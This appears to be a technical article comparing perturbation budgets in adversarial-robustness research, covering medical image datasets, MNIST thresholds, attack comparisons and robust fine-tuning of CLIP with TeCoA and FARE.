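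The new network reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy) on PathMNIST, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The argument depends on the perturbation leaving visible features unchanged, so too large a budget would undermine it.

The researchers also trained robust networks with TRADES at 4/255 and tested them at the same budget:

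| Dataset | Clean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| OctMNIST | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| OrganSMNIST | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| BreastMNIST | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The attack lowers the score by 18.6 points on PathMNIST but only 5.8 on OrganSMNIST, so the same budget is a much harder test on some medical images than on others. Ordinary networks scored almost zero under attack on all five sets.

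When the researchers repeated the training at 8/255, the robust networks became slightly less accurate on clean images. Networks trained only on nonrobust features gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others. The two main patterns held, as robust training still lowered clean accuracy and nonrobust features alone still gave results well above chance.

The check covers accuracy on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show whether 8/255 would change another finding, that robust networks are more accurate on images with corruptions such as blur and noise. At 4/255, robust training raised accuracy on corrupted PathMNIST images from 24.9% to 45.8%, and on corrupted OctMNIST images from 27.7% to 60.9%.

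Results on the same dataset are hard to compare without an agreed budget. This study reports a robust accuracy of 57.5% on PathMNIST, and *SORA* reports 35.5%. The 57.5% is a balanced accuracy at 4/255 after training with ten-step attacks, while the 35.5% is an ordinary accuracy at 8/255 after training with one-step attacks. The networks and image sizes also differ.

### CT slices with four times the CIFAR-10 budget

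Azimi and colleagues set 32/255 for MNIST, 8/255 for the CT slices in OrganAMNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They explain that MNIST tolerates larger perturbations "due to its binary nature", while CIFAR-10 needs smaller ones to keep the images looking right. They don't explain the value for OrganAMNIST.

Greyscale medical images thus get four times the budget of colour photographs here, but less than half the budget of colour images in *SORA*. CT slices and tissue images differ, so both choices could be reasonable. Both papers cite the visibility of perturbations to justify their budgets, but neither measures it.

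The appeal to convention is also weak. The CIFAR-10 budget is 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and the MNIST budget is 0.125 instead of 0.3. Researchers use 2/255 on CIFAR-10 for certified defences, but this defence has no certificate.

On CIFAR-10, the best hybrid network lowered PGD's success rate by 11.4% and the Square Attack's by 95.7%, relative to an ordinary convolutional network. Two of the other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, have no epsilon in the paper's settings, so they should eventually fool any classifier. They succeeded only 67% to 77% of the time against the hybrid CIFAR-10 networks, so they probably failed to find perturbations that exist, a problem that a different budget would not fix. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for at most five iterations per search step.

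### MNIST below 0.3

Some recent MNIST work uses budgets well below 0.3. *QShield* uses 32/255, and *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* tests 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, with L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2. The researchers say they chose these values to follow convention. The middle values, 8/255 and L2 0.5, match the standard budgets for CIFAR-10, so the convention seems to have come from that dataset.

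Their networks are small, with no convolutional layers and only 1,000 training images. Accuracy under FGSM was:

| Budget | Ordinary training | FGSM training at the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 89.3% | 85.9% to 90.9% |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| 8/255 | 66.1% | 80.4% |
| 16/255 | 29.6% | 72.1% |
| 32/255 | 3.8% | 53.3% |

None of these figures can stand beside the older results at 0.3. A brightness threshold protects MNIST's mostly black or white pixels, and the budget determines which thresholds work and how many grey pixels an attacker can push across the midpoint:

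| Budget | Smallest gap left between blank and inked pixels | Pixel values that can cross 0.5 | L2 length if all 784 pixels change fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 32/255 | 0.75 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 3.51 |
| 0.25 (about 64/255) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 7.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 8.40 |

Suppose a network learns to ignore any pixel value below 0.15. A perturbation of 32/255 can raise a blank pixel only to about 0.125, which the network ignores, but a perturbation of 0.3 can push every blank pixel past the threshold. The network could therefore have very high robust accuracy at 32/255 and none at 0.3, much as the 2017 network failed at budgets slightly above the one used in its training.

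The 94.0% that Melis and colleagues certified at 0.3 is also a lower bound for the same network at 32/255, because 32/255 is a smaller budget. A score at 32/255 does not provide a lower bound at 0.3.

When pixels are nearly binary, clipping to the valid range also cancels many of the attacker's changes, because pixels already at the minimum can't go lower and those at the maximum can't go higher. With FGSM at 32/255, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 3.51 before clipping and 2.63 after. The average sum of absolute changes after clipping was 55.8, equivalent to changing about 57% of the pixels by the full 32/255.

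Two attacks at the same epsilon can differ even more. *Representational Geometry* uses FGSM and an "L-infinity" attack that scales the gradient so that only its largest entry moves a pixel by the full epsilon. At 8/255, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the "L-infinity" attack. An ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the "L-infinity" attack. The researchers acknowledge that using the same epsilon did not make the tests equal, and suggest matching attacks by the size of the change they make to the image.

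The PGD attack in *QShield* has a related weakness on MNIST. It takes ten steps of 2 grey levels under a budget of 32, so it can move a pixel at most 20 levels from its random starting point, and fewer than a third of the pixels can reach the limit. On CT slices, where the budget is 8, the same steps can move a pixel across the whole allowed range.

### CLIP and the models built on it

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on image-caption pairs brings matching embeddings close together. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short caption for each class and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This lets CLIP classify images from datasets it wasn't trained to sort, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

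Robust training can damage this ability. Two well-known methods, TeCoA and FARE, fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs, with L-infinity budgets at or below ImageNet's usual 4/255. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2022 with a budget of 1/255. It trains the encoder to match each attacked photograph with the caption for its correct class. Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE in 2024 and trained it at 2/255 and 4/255.

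FARE needs no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, it minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|\varphi(x_i+\delta)-\varphi_0(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

over the training images. The new encoder should give every attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean one. Other models can then use it as a replacement without retraining. LLaVA, for example, passes CLIP's image embeddings to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures.

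The formula also helps explain why the budgets are small. At a budget of zero, the original encoder already has a loss of zero, so it doesn't need to change. As the budget grows, the new encoder must rely less on the fine detail that the original used, and its embeddings of clean images move further from the originals. Fine-tuning on ImageNet can limit the loss of accuracy on similar photographs, but it helps less with other kinds of images, such as satellite images. FARE's 4/255 version is less accurate than its 2/255 version on clean images from datasets outside its training. An ordinary ImageNet classifier also loses accuracy at larger budgets, but it only needs to stay accurate on one set of classes.

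Even 1/255 is a substantial change to a large image. CLIP encoders commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and changing every colour value by 1/255 gives an L2 length of 1.52, compared with 1.74 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. TeCoA's budget of 1/255 is also close to the 1.1/255 that the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives as equivalent to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but their estimate applies to untrained networks, so the match is probably a coincidence.
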